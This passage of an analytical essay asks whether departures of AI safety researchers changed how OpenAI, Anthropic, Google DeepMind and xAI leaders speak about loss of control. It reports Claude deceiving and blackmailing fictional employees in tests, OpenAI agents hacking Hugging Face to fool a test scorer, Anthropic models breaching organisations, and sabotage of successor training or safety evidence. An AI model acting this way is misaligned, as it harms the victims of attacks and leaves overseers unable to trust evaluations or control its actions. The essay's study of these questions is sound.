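Altman's live remarks support the claim slightly more. In a clip from Stanford, STVP's *The subtle dangers of AGI* (2024), he said he was "more concerned about the subtle dangers" than the cataclysmic ones because people were more likely to overlook them, though he called the cataclysmic dangers serious and real. He emphasised cyberattacks and job losses in a 2026 interview, according to the news site gentic.news, but this is weak evidence because it is a minor outlet's summary. However, he had also talked this way before the departures. When he told ABC News in 2023 that OpenAI was "a little bit scared", he gave disinformation and cyberattacks as examples.

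The clearest change is narrower than the claim suggests. Altman kept using the word "alignment" in some of his essays but stopped describing what the worst failure of alignment would look like.

### The exits of 2021

The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI around 2021, and Altman alluded to such exits in *Reflections* when he wrote of colleagues who "split off and become competitors". OpenAI's leaders did not become less outspoken after those exits, and they gave their starkest warnings two years later.

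They issued those warnings when OpenAI had very few alignment researchers, so the number of worried researchers was evidently a poor guide to how much the leaders would say. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post from 2023, put OpenAI's scalable alignment team at about seven people in a company of about 400. The post did not blame OpenAI, which wanted to hire more such people but could find few good ones.

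The researchers' rank may matter more than their number. By July 2023 Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, had made aligning superintelligence his "core research focus". Winning over someone that senior could affect OpenAI more than losing a dozen researchers, and losing him could then matter more than losing all of them. This would reconcile what followed the 2021 departures with what followed those in 2024, but the claim would then be about one man's standing rather than departures in general.

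Two other things changed between 2021 and 2023. ChatGPT brought OpenAI's leaders an audience of millions and invitations from governments, which gave them more occasions to issue warnings. OpenAI also now had a rival, founded by its former staff, with a reputation for taking safety seriously. The departures could therefore have made OpenAI's leaders say more about danger, because they had to compete for the same recruits, but nobody has shown that this happened.

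### Did changed priorities drive people out?

The departures may have resulted from the change rather than caused it. If OpenAI's leaders had already decided to put products first, they would have talked less about losing control, and the employees who cared most about it would have left because of the decision. Leike described his resignation as the end of a long disagreement about priorities. Kahn's sources said managers were refusing requests for computing power from Leike's team well before he quit.

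If this explanation is right, people who left would complain about decisions already made, and the tone would have softened even if they had stayed. Neither follows from the departures explanation. The events of spring 2024 therefore fit this explanation well, but they also fit the lost-influence version of the claim, in which the leaders cared less because nobody with standing was pressing them. Public statements aren't enough to tell the two apart, but records of who commented on Altman's drafts, and which comments he rejected, would help.

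In *Reflections*, Altman attributed the exits to growth, writing that "teams tend to turn over as they scale" and that interests naturally diverge when a company grows so fast. Weekly users had risen from about 100 million to more than 300 million since the board crisis. Growth like that should raise turnover on every team, but the safety researchers seem to have left unusually fast.

The attempt to remove Altman in November 2023 could have caused both the exits and the change in language. Afterwards, the safety-minded directors lost their seats and Sutskever lost his influence. Altman may also have come to associate talk of catastrophe with the people who had fired him. He later called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included", and said everyone had then returned to work "in a more cohesive and positive way". If the crisis was the cause, the departures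 and the softer language should both begin after November 2023, as they did at OpenAI, and neither should appear at a company that had no such crisis.

### Commercial pressure, regulation, China and changed beliefs

If commercial pressure explains the change, OpenAI's leaders should have started talking less about every frightening subject at the same time, because investors and customers dislike misuse as much as misalignment. Altman's essays fit this explanation better than they fit the one based on departures. When he published *The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI was reportedly close to raising about $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion, which Axios thought gave him plenty of incentive to describe how valuable AI could be. In *Reflections* he admitted that the founders had not expected to need "such a crazy amount of capital". But OpenAI was already selling a popular product in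 the spring of 2023, when its leaders gave their most alarming warnings. Some critics answer that those warnings were a form of advertising, but Salib found that implausible because companies do not normally market a product by telling customers that it might kill them.

Regulation would give executives a reason to express worry about distant systems while reassuring people about current ones. CNBC Africa's *Tech execs say a type of AI that can outdo humans is coming* (2024) dated Altman's change in tone to the period when governments began trying to restrain AI companies. In 2023 he told a Senate committee that if the technology went wrong "it can go quite wrong" (quoted in KDnuggets' *Introducing Superalignment by OpenAI*, 2023), and that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent this. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would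 be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

OpenAI's written position was steadier. In November 2025 the company wanted "minimal additional regulatory burdens" on almost all uses of existing AI and no "50-state patchwork" of rules, but it expected to work closely with several governments if superintelligence arrived quickly. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had made much the same distinction between present and future systems in May 2023. Unlike the departures, a motive to avoid regulation can explain that continuity.

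If rivalry with China explains OpenAI's language, its executives should talk less about AI itself and more about who builds it first, and they should resist any slowdown. OpenAI's documents generally refer to authoritarian regimes rather than to China by name. In March 2025 the company warned that such regimes might pull ahead of democracies. But Altman had already written in February 2023 that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could cause grievous harm, in the same sentence as his warning about misalignment. And in November 2025 OpenAI was willing to discuss slowing the whole field, which is the opposite of what we would expect from such rivalry.

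OpenAI's explanation is that its beliefs changed. "We used to view the development of AGI as a discontinuous moment," it wrote in March 2025, but it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. People who expect gradual progress think they can release each system, see what goes wrong and fix the next one, instead of having only one chance to get safety right, as they would with a sudden leap. A leader who came to believe this would talk less about sudden catastrophe but still discuss misalignment as an engineering problem, as OpenAI did in the March document. If the departures explained the change in language, we would expect OpenAI to have stopped discussing misalignment too.

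There are two reasons for doubt. First, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI five months earlier, accused it of using the same document to rewrite its history. The document presented the cautious release of the GPT-2 model in 2019 as a product of the old view. Second, Altman had already argued for adjusting to powerful AI "incrementally" in February 2023, and his belief in gradual progress did not stop him from issuing a stark warning then.

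OpenAI warned of catastrophe again in November 2025, when most of the people in the table had already left. A change of belief could explain this, because beliefs can change back if the evidence does, whereas employees who leave mostly don't return.

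## What do Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI show by comparison?

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI competed with OpenAI for the same customers and chips but had different histories with their safety staff, so comparing them can help separate the effect of the departures from other causes. If worried employees drive what executives say, Anthropic's executives should have sounded more alarmed than OpenAI's after 2024, and Google DeepMind's statements should have changed little as long as its safety researchers stayed. xAI, which Elon Musk launched in 2023, should have warned least, because it seems to have had the fewest safety researchers.

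### Amodei's warnings from 2024 to early 2026

Anthropic gained Jan Leike and several others from OpenAI, including John Schulman. Schulman left in February 2025, and Dylan Scandinaro moved from Anthropic to OpenAI a year later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his co-founders had also come from OpenAI, so the company's leaders as well as its staff included people worried about AI's risks.

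Amodei's writing does not closely track the new arrivals. In October 2024, five months after Leike left OpenAI, he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on how AI might cure diseases and reduce poverty. He explained that he usually focused on risks because they stood between people and a good future, but this essay was about that future. Altman had published the equally hopeful *Intelligence Age* less than three weeks earlier.

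Amodei was gaining alarmed researchers while Altman was losing them, yet both wrote optimistic essays in the same season. A shortage of worried colleagues cannot explain Amodei's essay, so it may not be needed to explain Altman's. Amodei did at least tell readers why he left out the dangers.

Amodei returned to them in April 2025 with *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. He argued that developers do not understand how their systems work, so they cannot rule out that a model has learned to deceive people or seek power. He wanted tools that could reliably detect most such problems by 2027. In an interview that September, he put the chance of AI going very badly at 25%, though a figure like that covers misuse and other disasters as well as loss of control.

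Amodei discussed five kinds of danger in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, beginning with AI systems acting against human interests. He rejected the idea that catastrophe was inevitable. He also described Anthropic's own experiments, in which its model Claude had sometimes deceived people or blackmailed fictional employees. By comparison, Altman had given social media feeds as his example of misaligned AI the previous summer.

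Those experiments are the best evidence from Anthropic that employees shape what executives say. Amodei could describe a misbehaving model in detail because his staff had built the tests and reported the results. But he was already worried in 2016, five years before Anthropic was founded, when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems might cause harmful accidents.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, Amodei said AI progress was too fast and called for regulation to force the leading companies to slow down, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). Anthropic was under heavy commercial pressure at the time. Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry* reported that the company was raising more than $20 billion and preparing for a public listing. Commercial pressure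 therefore does not always stop a chief executive from speaking out. It may have affected Amodei less than Altman, though, because Anthropic's reputation depends on taking safety seriously, and warnings are consistent with that.

### What Mrinank Sharma's letter says

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, which worked on preventing misuse and misalignment. He announced his resignation on X on 9 February 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*. Anthropic told CNN that he was neither its head of safety, as several headlines called him, nor in charge of its broader safeguards.

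The most quoted line of his letter is "The world is in peril". He wrote that the peril came not just from AI or bioweapons but from "a whole series of interconnected crises", and he feared that people's power to affect the world was growing faster than their wisdom. His warning was about civilisation as a whole, and he did not describe an AI system escaping human control.

In a shorter passage about Anthropic, Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and that within the organisation "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He said he had seen the same thing in himself and in society at large. He did not say what the pressures were, who applied them or whether anyone had given in.

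The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* interpreted the letter as suggesting that Anthropic had drifted from its founding principles, and gave its own list of compromises, such as accepting money from authoritarian regimes and working with the US Department of Defense. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* saw the same implication but found the letter too vague to support much, and joked that perhaps his stock had just vested.

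In much of the letter, Sharma sounds content. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns* quotes him as saying he had "achieved what I wanted to here". He was proud of his research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users, and of the defences he had helped build against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He planned to write, move back to Britain and perhaps take a degree in poetry.

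Sharma was probably freer to criticise his employer than the people who left OpenAI before May 2024. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop former staff from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. That version took effect two weeks after Sharma's announcement, but Anthropic described its governance promises as similar to those in the previous version. If Sharma had a specific accusation, he chose not to make it, perhaps out of loyalty or because he still had to keep the details confidential. He may still say more, since William Saunders took seven months to explain why he left OpenAI.

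Fortune (2026) reported that Sharma's letter reached about a million views in two days. Leike's thread about OpenAI reached 6.1 million, and the one Jacob Coxon posted when he left Anthropic in September 2026 reached more than 100 million. Other people left Anthropic around the same time as Sharma, but NDTV reported that two of them, Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur, were going to start something new. Sharma's exit shows that even a company whose leaders worry about AI could leave a safety researcher uneasy, but it does not show that Anthropic had stopped listening to its safety staff.

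### The pledge to pause

On 24 February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules it had used since September 2023 to manage catastrophic risks. The old policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic had committed to pausing a model's development and release if the model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, confirms that Anthropic dropped this commitment, although it kept all its existing safeguards.

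Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. In its view, if one company stops while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do useful safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations, "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

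An appendix still contains a conditional promise to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors, provided that all those with comparable models can make such an argument themselves. If three companies are level and one of them is careless, neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no lead and not every competitor is safe. Anthropic would lose the most by pausing in this kind of race, which is perhaps also where people worried about losing control would most want a pause.

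Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped invent such policies with METR in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) wrote that he had pushed for the change for about a year. By his account, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. The old policy seemed to require the company to protect its models from state-backed attackers by then. He saw no plausible way to do that without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much.

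Karnofsky did not think a lone pause would persuade other companies or governments to act. There is a wide "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that the risks are low but cannot yet show convincingly that they are high. Anthropic had been in that position over biological weapons for nine months, despite a large trial meant to settle the question. A company that paused in the grey zone would probably seem to be raising a false alarm. Karnofsky did not rule out a lone pause in future, but he did not want Anthropic to be bound to one.

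The old rules, which were meant to make Anthropic careful, may also have made its risk assessments of its own models less honest. As Williams and Freund explain, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it.

These are serious arguments, but they apply just as well to 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. Explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that the dangers would be clear to the world by the time it reached the higher levels, and that governments would help. Instead, it said, governments had acted slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation. Karnofsky thought the poor prospects for regulation had been apparent for a while, and said his main reason for changing the policy was that its design was flawed.

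How firm the pledge had been is disputed. The original version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor, and a later version extended the exception to competitors that were merely about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The written policy therefore never committed Anthropic to stop regardless of what competitors did. But in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

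In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi treated the change as a question of trust and noted that Karnofsky had not been at Anthropic when it made the commitments. Williams and Freund were less troubled. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and on balance they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also thought a pause would have been a credible alarm, and a report admitting high risk while defending a release would not have the same effect.

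Concerned staff did not prevent the weaker commitment, and one of them, Karnofsky, led the work on it. He had spent years arguing that AI could be catastrophic, though he also had a financial interest in Anthropic's success because he is married to its president. The number of worried employees is a poor predictor of what a company will promise, because people who are equally afraid of losing control of AI can disagree about whether a careful company should stop.

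Anthropic softened its pledge but not its language about misalignment. The new policy added a category, "high-stakes sabotage", for AI systems that could irreversibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe. In the near term, Anthropic considered such sabotage most likely inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence people use to judge its safety. Few company documents describe loss of control so precisely. Anthropic promised to report on the capabilities of models in this category and on its monitoring. It recommended that developers make a strong argument that these models will not carry out such sabotage, and it expected to meet that standard itself but did not guarantee that it would.

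At Davos a month earlier, Amodei had asked for regulation to slow the whole industry. Both that request and the weaker pledge follow from the belief that no company can safely stop by itself. By that logic, Anthropic should have lobbied hard for binding rules, but Williams and Freund thought its efforts fell short of what its own argument required.

Employees lost a rule they could hold managers to in the rewrite, but Anthropic promised staff with regular clearance the unredacted versions of new reports on its models' risks. Staff who read them can make better-informed objections, although the chief executive and one designated officer still make most of the decisions. Anthropic can also change the policy whenever it likes, and it had published three further versions by the end of May.

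### Hinton, Hassabis and Google DeepMind

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 after about ten years. He said he left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how this affected Google, and added that the company had acted very responsibly. Unlike Leike, Hinton was not protesting against his employer, although CNN groups his exit with later ones by alarmed researchers. He left for more freedom, as Miles Brundage did when he left OpenAI the following year.

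Google's leaders kept speaking publicly about the risk after Hinton left. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the statement on extinction later that month. This counts only slightly against the claim, because Hinton had worked in Google's own research division, which was just then merging with DeepMind, and had probably never been the person pressing Hassabis about misalignment.

Few of DeepMind's safety researchers have left with a public warning. Only one former employee signed the "Right to Warn" letter, against seven from OpenAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) later wrote that researchers "particularly from Google" had resigned over safety, usually after years of work, but that remark covers all of Google and gives no number or dates. More researchers may have left DeepMind than the letter suggests, since neither the letter nor the article would capture quiet departures. Nobody has published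 an estimate for DeepMind like Daniel Kokotajlo's for OpenAI.

DeepMind also kept Shane Legg, its most senior scientist worried about AI. Legg, a co-founder, had warned about superhuman AI since before the company existed, and he signed the 2023 statement. In April 2025 he and DeepMind's safety researchers published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper about preventing severe harm from AI that focuses mostly on misuse and misalignment. Ilya Sutskever, who held a similar position at OpenAI, had left that company a year earlier.

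Hassabis's language changed little. In October 2023 he said the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. In an April 2025 interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, he worried that people would use AI for harm and that it might be hard to keep control of AI systems as they became more powerful and autonomous. Altman, by contrast, had sometimes emphasised misuse over loss of control in live conversation.

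By early 2026, Hassabis and Amodei had both suggested that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In saying so, they acknowledged that slowing down might be safer while excusing their own companies for continuing at full speed.

DeepMind fits the claim because it kept its senior safety people and its leader's tone stayed steady. But DeepMind also had no board crisis like OpenAI's, and it could draw on Google's profits rather than seek new investors every year. Either difference could explain the steady tone.

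### Musk and xAI

In 2014 Musk called AI probably the biggest existential threat to humanity. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He launched xAI that July but kept talking about extinction. In 2024 he put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10% or 20%, a figure he credited partly to Hinton.

He seems to have had few safety staff to prompt him. At least three people who had worked on safety at xAI, including its head of product safety, announced their departures around the turn of 2026. In February, a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at the company. That is one person's judgement, and former employees of a troubled company may be harsh, but public events give it some support. CNN reported that Grok, xAI's chatbot, could make non-consensual pornographic images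 of women and children for weeks before the company stepped in.

Two of xAI's co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, also announced that month that they were leaving, within about a day of each other. Half of the original twelve co-founders had then left. At least five other employees left in the same week, as xAI was merging with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk said he had reorganised xAI to speed up its growth, which "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". CNN could not establish why the co-founders had left. Without evidence that they were pressing Musk about misalignment, we can't tell from their exits whether losing people who do so changes what he says.

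Musk talked about extinction at least as much as Amodei or Hassabis did, even though xAI had fewer employees worried about it. Worried employees are therefore not necessary for a leader to warn strongly in public. Musk had held his view for nearly a decade before xAI existed, and he had other reasons to repeat it, including his long quarrel with OpenAI.

When Musk launched xAI, he argued that an AI built to be as curious and truth-seeking as possible would want to keep humans around because people are interesting. Many alignment researchers find this unconvincing, since a curious machine might be interested in people the way a biologist is interested in mice. But someone who believes Musk's argument can sincerely fear AI and still see little need to hire a large safety team.

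xAI does not rule out a weaker form of the link. Employees might matter only for leaders who are undecided, or who worry in private and need a push to say so in public. Altman had sounded as alarmed as Musk in 2015 and had become more changeable by 2023, so he may have been easier to influence in either direction.

### Four companies and self-selection

Anthropic and DeepMind each kept their senior internal voices, and each had a leader who kept warning about loss of control. Neither was true of OpenAI, if one overlooks its franker document of November 2025. xAI did not keep its senior internal voices but did have a leader who kept warning. The two factors therefore matched, both present or both absent, at three of the four companies. If a coin toss decided whether each company had such a leader, they would match at three or more companies 31% of the time, so this pattern is weak evidence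 of a connection.

Even a perfect match would not show whether staff influence leaders or leaders influence staff, because researchers choose their employers. A researcher who worries about misalignment is more likely to apply to a company whose chief executive writes about it, and to leave one whose chief executive has stopped. Anthropic would then have both worried staff and a worried leader even if the staff had no influence on what he wrote.

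There is some evidence that Anthropic's public language helped determine who worked there. In the LessWrong discussion, another commenter said that people had made career decisions because of the company's promise to pause. Karnofsky replied that this was probably partly true but that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples. Leike's arrival fits the same pattern, because he chose a company whose founders already shared many of his concerns.

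All four leaders also formed their views long before the period in question. A change of chief executive would be a better test, because people could compare the two leaders' statements while the staff stayed the same. None of the four companies changed chief executives from 2023 to June 2026, apart from the few days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board removed Altman.

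## Did employees change what executives said in 2026?

Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk were all still running their companies in September 2026, when all four backed a slower pace for AI over a single weekend. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for a way to slow it down, and a researcher's resignation had made international news just days before that weekend. But OpenAI's AI agents had also broken into another company that summer, which gave staff and executives the same reason for alarm at the same time. The order of events helps separate the employees' influence from that of the break-in.

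### The break-in at Hugging Face

Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves over long periods. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of them when they attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. About 1,200 agents had begun communicating on a message board, and about 700 of them coordinated the attack, according to Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?*. Their main aim was to find out how the test's automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

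The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had been able to use the board for months during training, but the company noticed only after the attack. This was a limited loss of control, because OpenAI could still shut the agents down once it knew what they were doing.

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack about a week before the staff letter. Anthropic announced two days after the letter that its own models had breached three organisations during tests, and Meta revealed a similar incident. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards, according to PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

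### The letter of 28 July

Employees of nearly a dozen companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Because no company or country wanted to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

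The employees' open letter was a request to prepare, and people could sign it without believing that anyone should slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz thought that this distinction and the decision not to spell out the full extent of the existential threat both helped attract signatures.

Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gave the total on the first day. It had reached 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote about the letter a day later, and it eventually passed 1,300. He also quoted a count by Andrew Trask, who searched the list of signatories for company names on the first evening and compared the results with staff numbers on LinkedIn:

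| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares are rough, but they suggest that worried researchers had gathered at Anthropic, as one would expect if they choose employers who share their concerns. Even so, OpenAI still had hundreds of employees willing to sign two years after the Superalignment team closed.

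The signatories included senior staff. Amodei and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, both signed. So did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Saachi Jain, who had just taken over its safety teams. Jan Leike and John Schulman, who had both left OpenAI in 2024, signed from their new companies. Mowshowitz's list of prominent signatories does not include Altman or Hassabis. The letter isn't evidence that Anthropic's employees persuaded their chief executive, because he signed it with them.

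Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the employees' call the same day. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI was more tentative. It said AI progress might "at some point in the future" be so fast that the world would need to pace it, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely.

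The letter gave broad support to an idea that some executives had already put forward. Altman and Hassabis had recently called for an international watchdog to vet the most advanced models, as Metz and Ghaffary noted in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. In June, Anthropic had argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily stop risky AI work. It warned that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

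The break-in may not have prompted the letter either. The letter based its case on automated AI research and did not mention Hugging Face. News of the break-in probably helped the letter gain signatures, though, by giving potential signers a fresh example of AI acting outside its instructions.

### Where the word "pacing" came from

Jasmine Wang coined the term "pacing" while she was a researcher at OpenAI, according to a letter she wrote with two colleagues after the company dismissed all three. Wang stands to gain credit from this claim, which NPR reported in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

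OpenAI's leaders had suggested a cap on the growth in AI capability in 2023, before people used the word "pace" for the idea. The word let people support slower progress without supporting a halt. Daniel Eth, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the back, at least not one that nobody could turn off.

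Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and another signatory, said most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". They wanted to prevent a sudden acceleration once AI systems did most of the research. An executive could support that without giving up much of the company's current business.

OpenAI used the word in its endorsement on 28 July. Within weeks, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, set out four ways to pace frontier AI development. One was a legal limit on risk, with independent assessors judging how dangerous each company's work was. The paper's example was 1% existential risk per month, which would add up to about 11% over a year. IFP, a think tank, later cited the letter in its policy recommendations.

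On 12 September Amodei used the word in the title of an essay and linked the phrase "pacing the frontier" to the letter's website. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed that day that "we need to pace the frontier". If Wang's account is right, the heads of both companies were now using an OpenAI researcher's word. This is better evidence of staff influence than anything in OpenAI's earlier record, which shows at most that safety staff commented on drafts. But executives may have borrowed the word because it suited a position they already held.

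### Pachocki's warning

In the week before OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published his post *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, Altman told Bloomberg TV that the industry had not done enough to explain AI's potential benefits. Pachocki, by contrast, wrote that "this is a time that calls for extreme caution," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*. He was concerned that nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly, and he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards.

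He gave a technical reason, saying that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. He also warned that a few people with powerful computers could gain extreme power, but he focused mainly on whether humans would stay in control.

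In *An Alien Mind*, Mowshowitz (2026) took him to mean that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but could not solve the problem without international coordination. The company's recent conduct makes that hard to judge. On 28 August, nine days before the post, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model. On 8 September, it said its AI agents were doing three days' work for every one its human researchers did (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

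Pachocki, who had Sutskever's old job, was both an employee pressing a concern about misalignment and one of the executives whose statements this section examines. OpenAI's leadership therefore again included someone who could warn about misalignment without having to persuade Altman to do it. His position also weakens the idea that OpenAI permanently lost this kind of leader in May 2024.

### Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies

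Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two days later, in seven posts on X on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, Pacific time. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) gives that date, while *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) puts the posts on Monday. *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) confirms that Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, when it learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. His exit therefore did not reduce Anthropic's safety staff, although some reports called him a safety researcher.

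He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither was acting responsibly. He said both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, which he thought would soon be able to hack anything and acquire "real power and resources". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes for civilisation, while Anthropic's staff had, but believed they had to build superintelligence first despite the risk because nobody else would act responsibly.

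Coxon did not accept that this justified continuing. He argued that a private company should not be the one to begin the last stage of the race, and that a solution might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also left the industry.

In his third post, Coxon claimed that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but "express fear privately". If he is right, we may learn little about what an executive believes from a softer public statement. Worried employees could still affect what executives say publicly by making candour easier or silence more embarrassing, without having to change anyone's mind.

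Outsiders cannot check what executives say in private. Coxon's later remarks also complicate his charge, because he told Axios that serious leaders in the industry were "on record" as expecting the potential for human extinction, so they had not hidden the fear entirely. But Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in reply to the thread that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". That weekend, in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. That is close to Coxon's complaint, although Amodei was accusing the industry and did not say that he had lied himself.

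Marks, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

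The number was less new than the coverage implied. Nolan pointed out that a typical machine learning researcher in a 2022 survey gave a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly severe from losing control of AI. In an August comment on the July letter, Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, had published a rough estimate of 40% for an outcome about as bad as extinction or worse. It was more unusual for the person in charge of alignment science to say publicly that his employer had no plan.

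One person's exit led others to speak up while keeping their jobs, contrary to Hirschman's worry that exit would weaken voice. According to paddo, Mowshowitz called their response a preference cascade, in which people reveal a privately held view once they see others doing so. Two OpenAI safety employees also wrote that the companies should slow down. The cascade had probably begun before Coxon posted, since many staff had already signed the July letter or published their own estimates.

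Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried about what it would do next, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" in oversight. He based his argument more on that pressure than on any secret he had learned, which is perhaps why colleagues could agree with him openly.

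### Amodei's essay and what other executives said

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon's thread. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote (Amodei, 2026). He said two things had convinced him over the past few months.

One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He thought an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might, within 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

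He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of third-party evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of models during training as well as afterwards.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
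3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking account of how hard it would be to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its competitors. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean "halting model training or technical progress". In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He now argued that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

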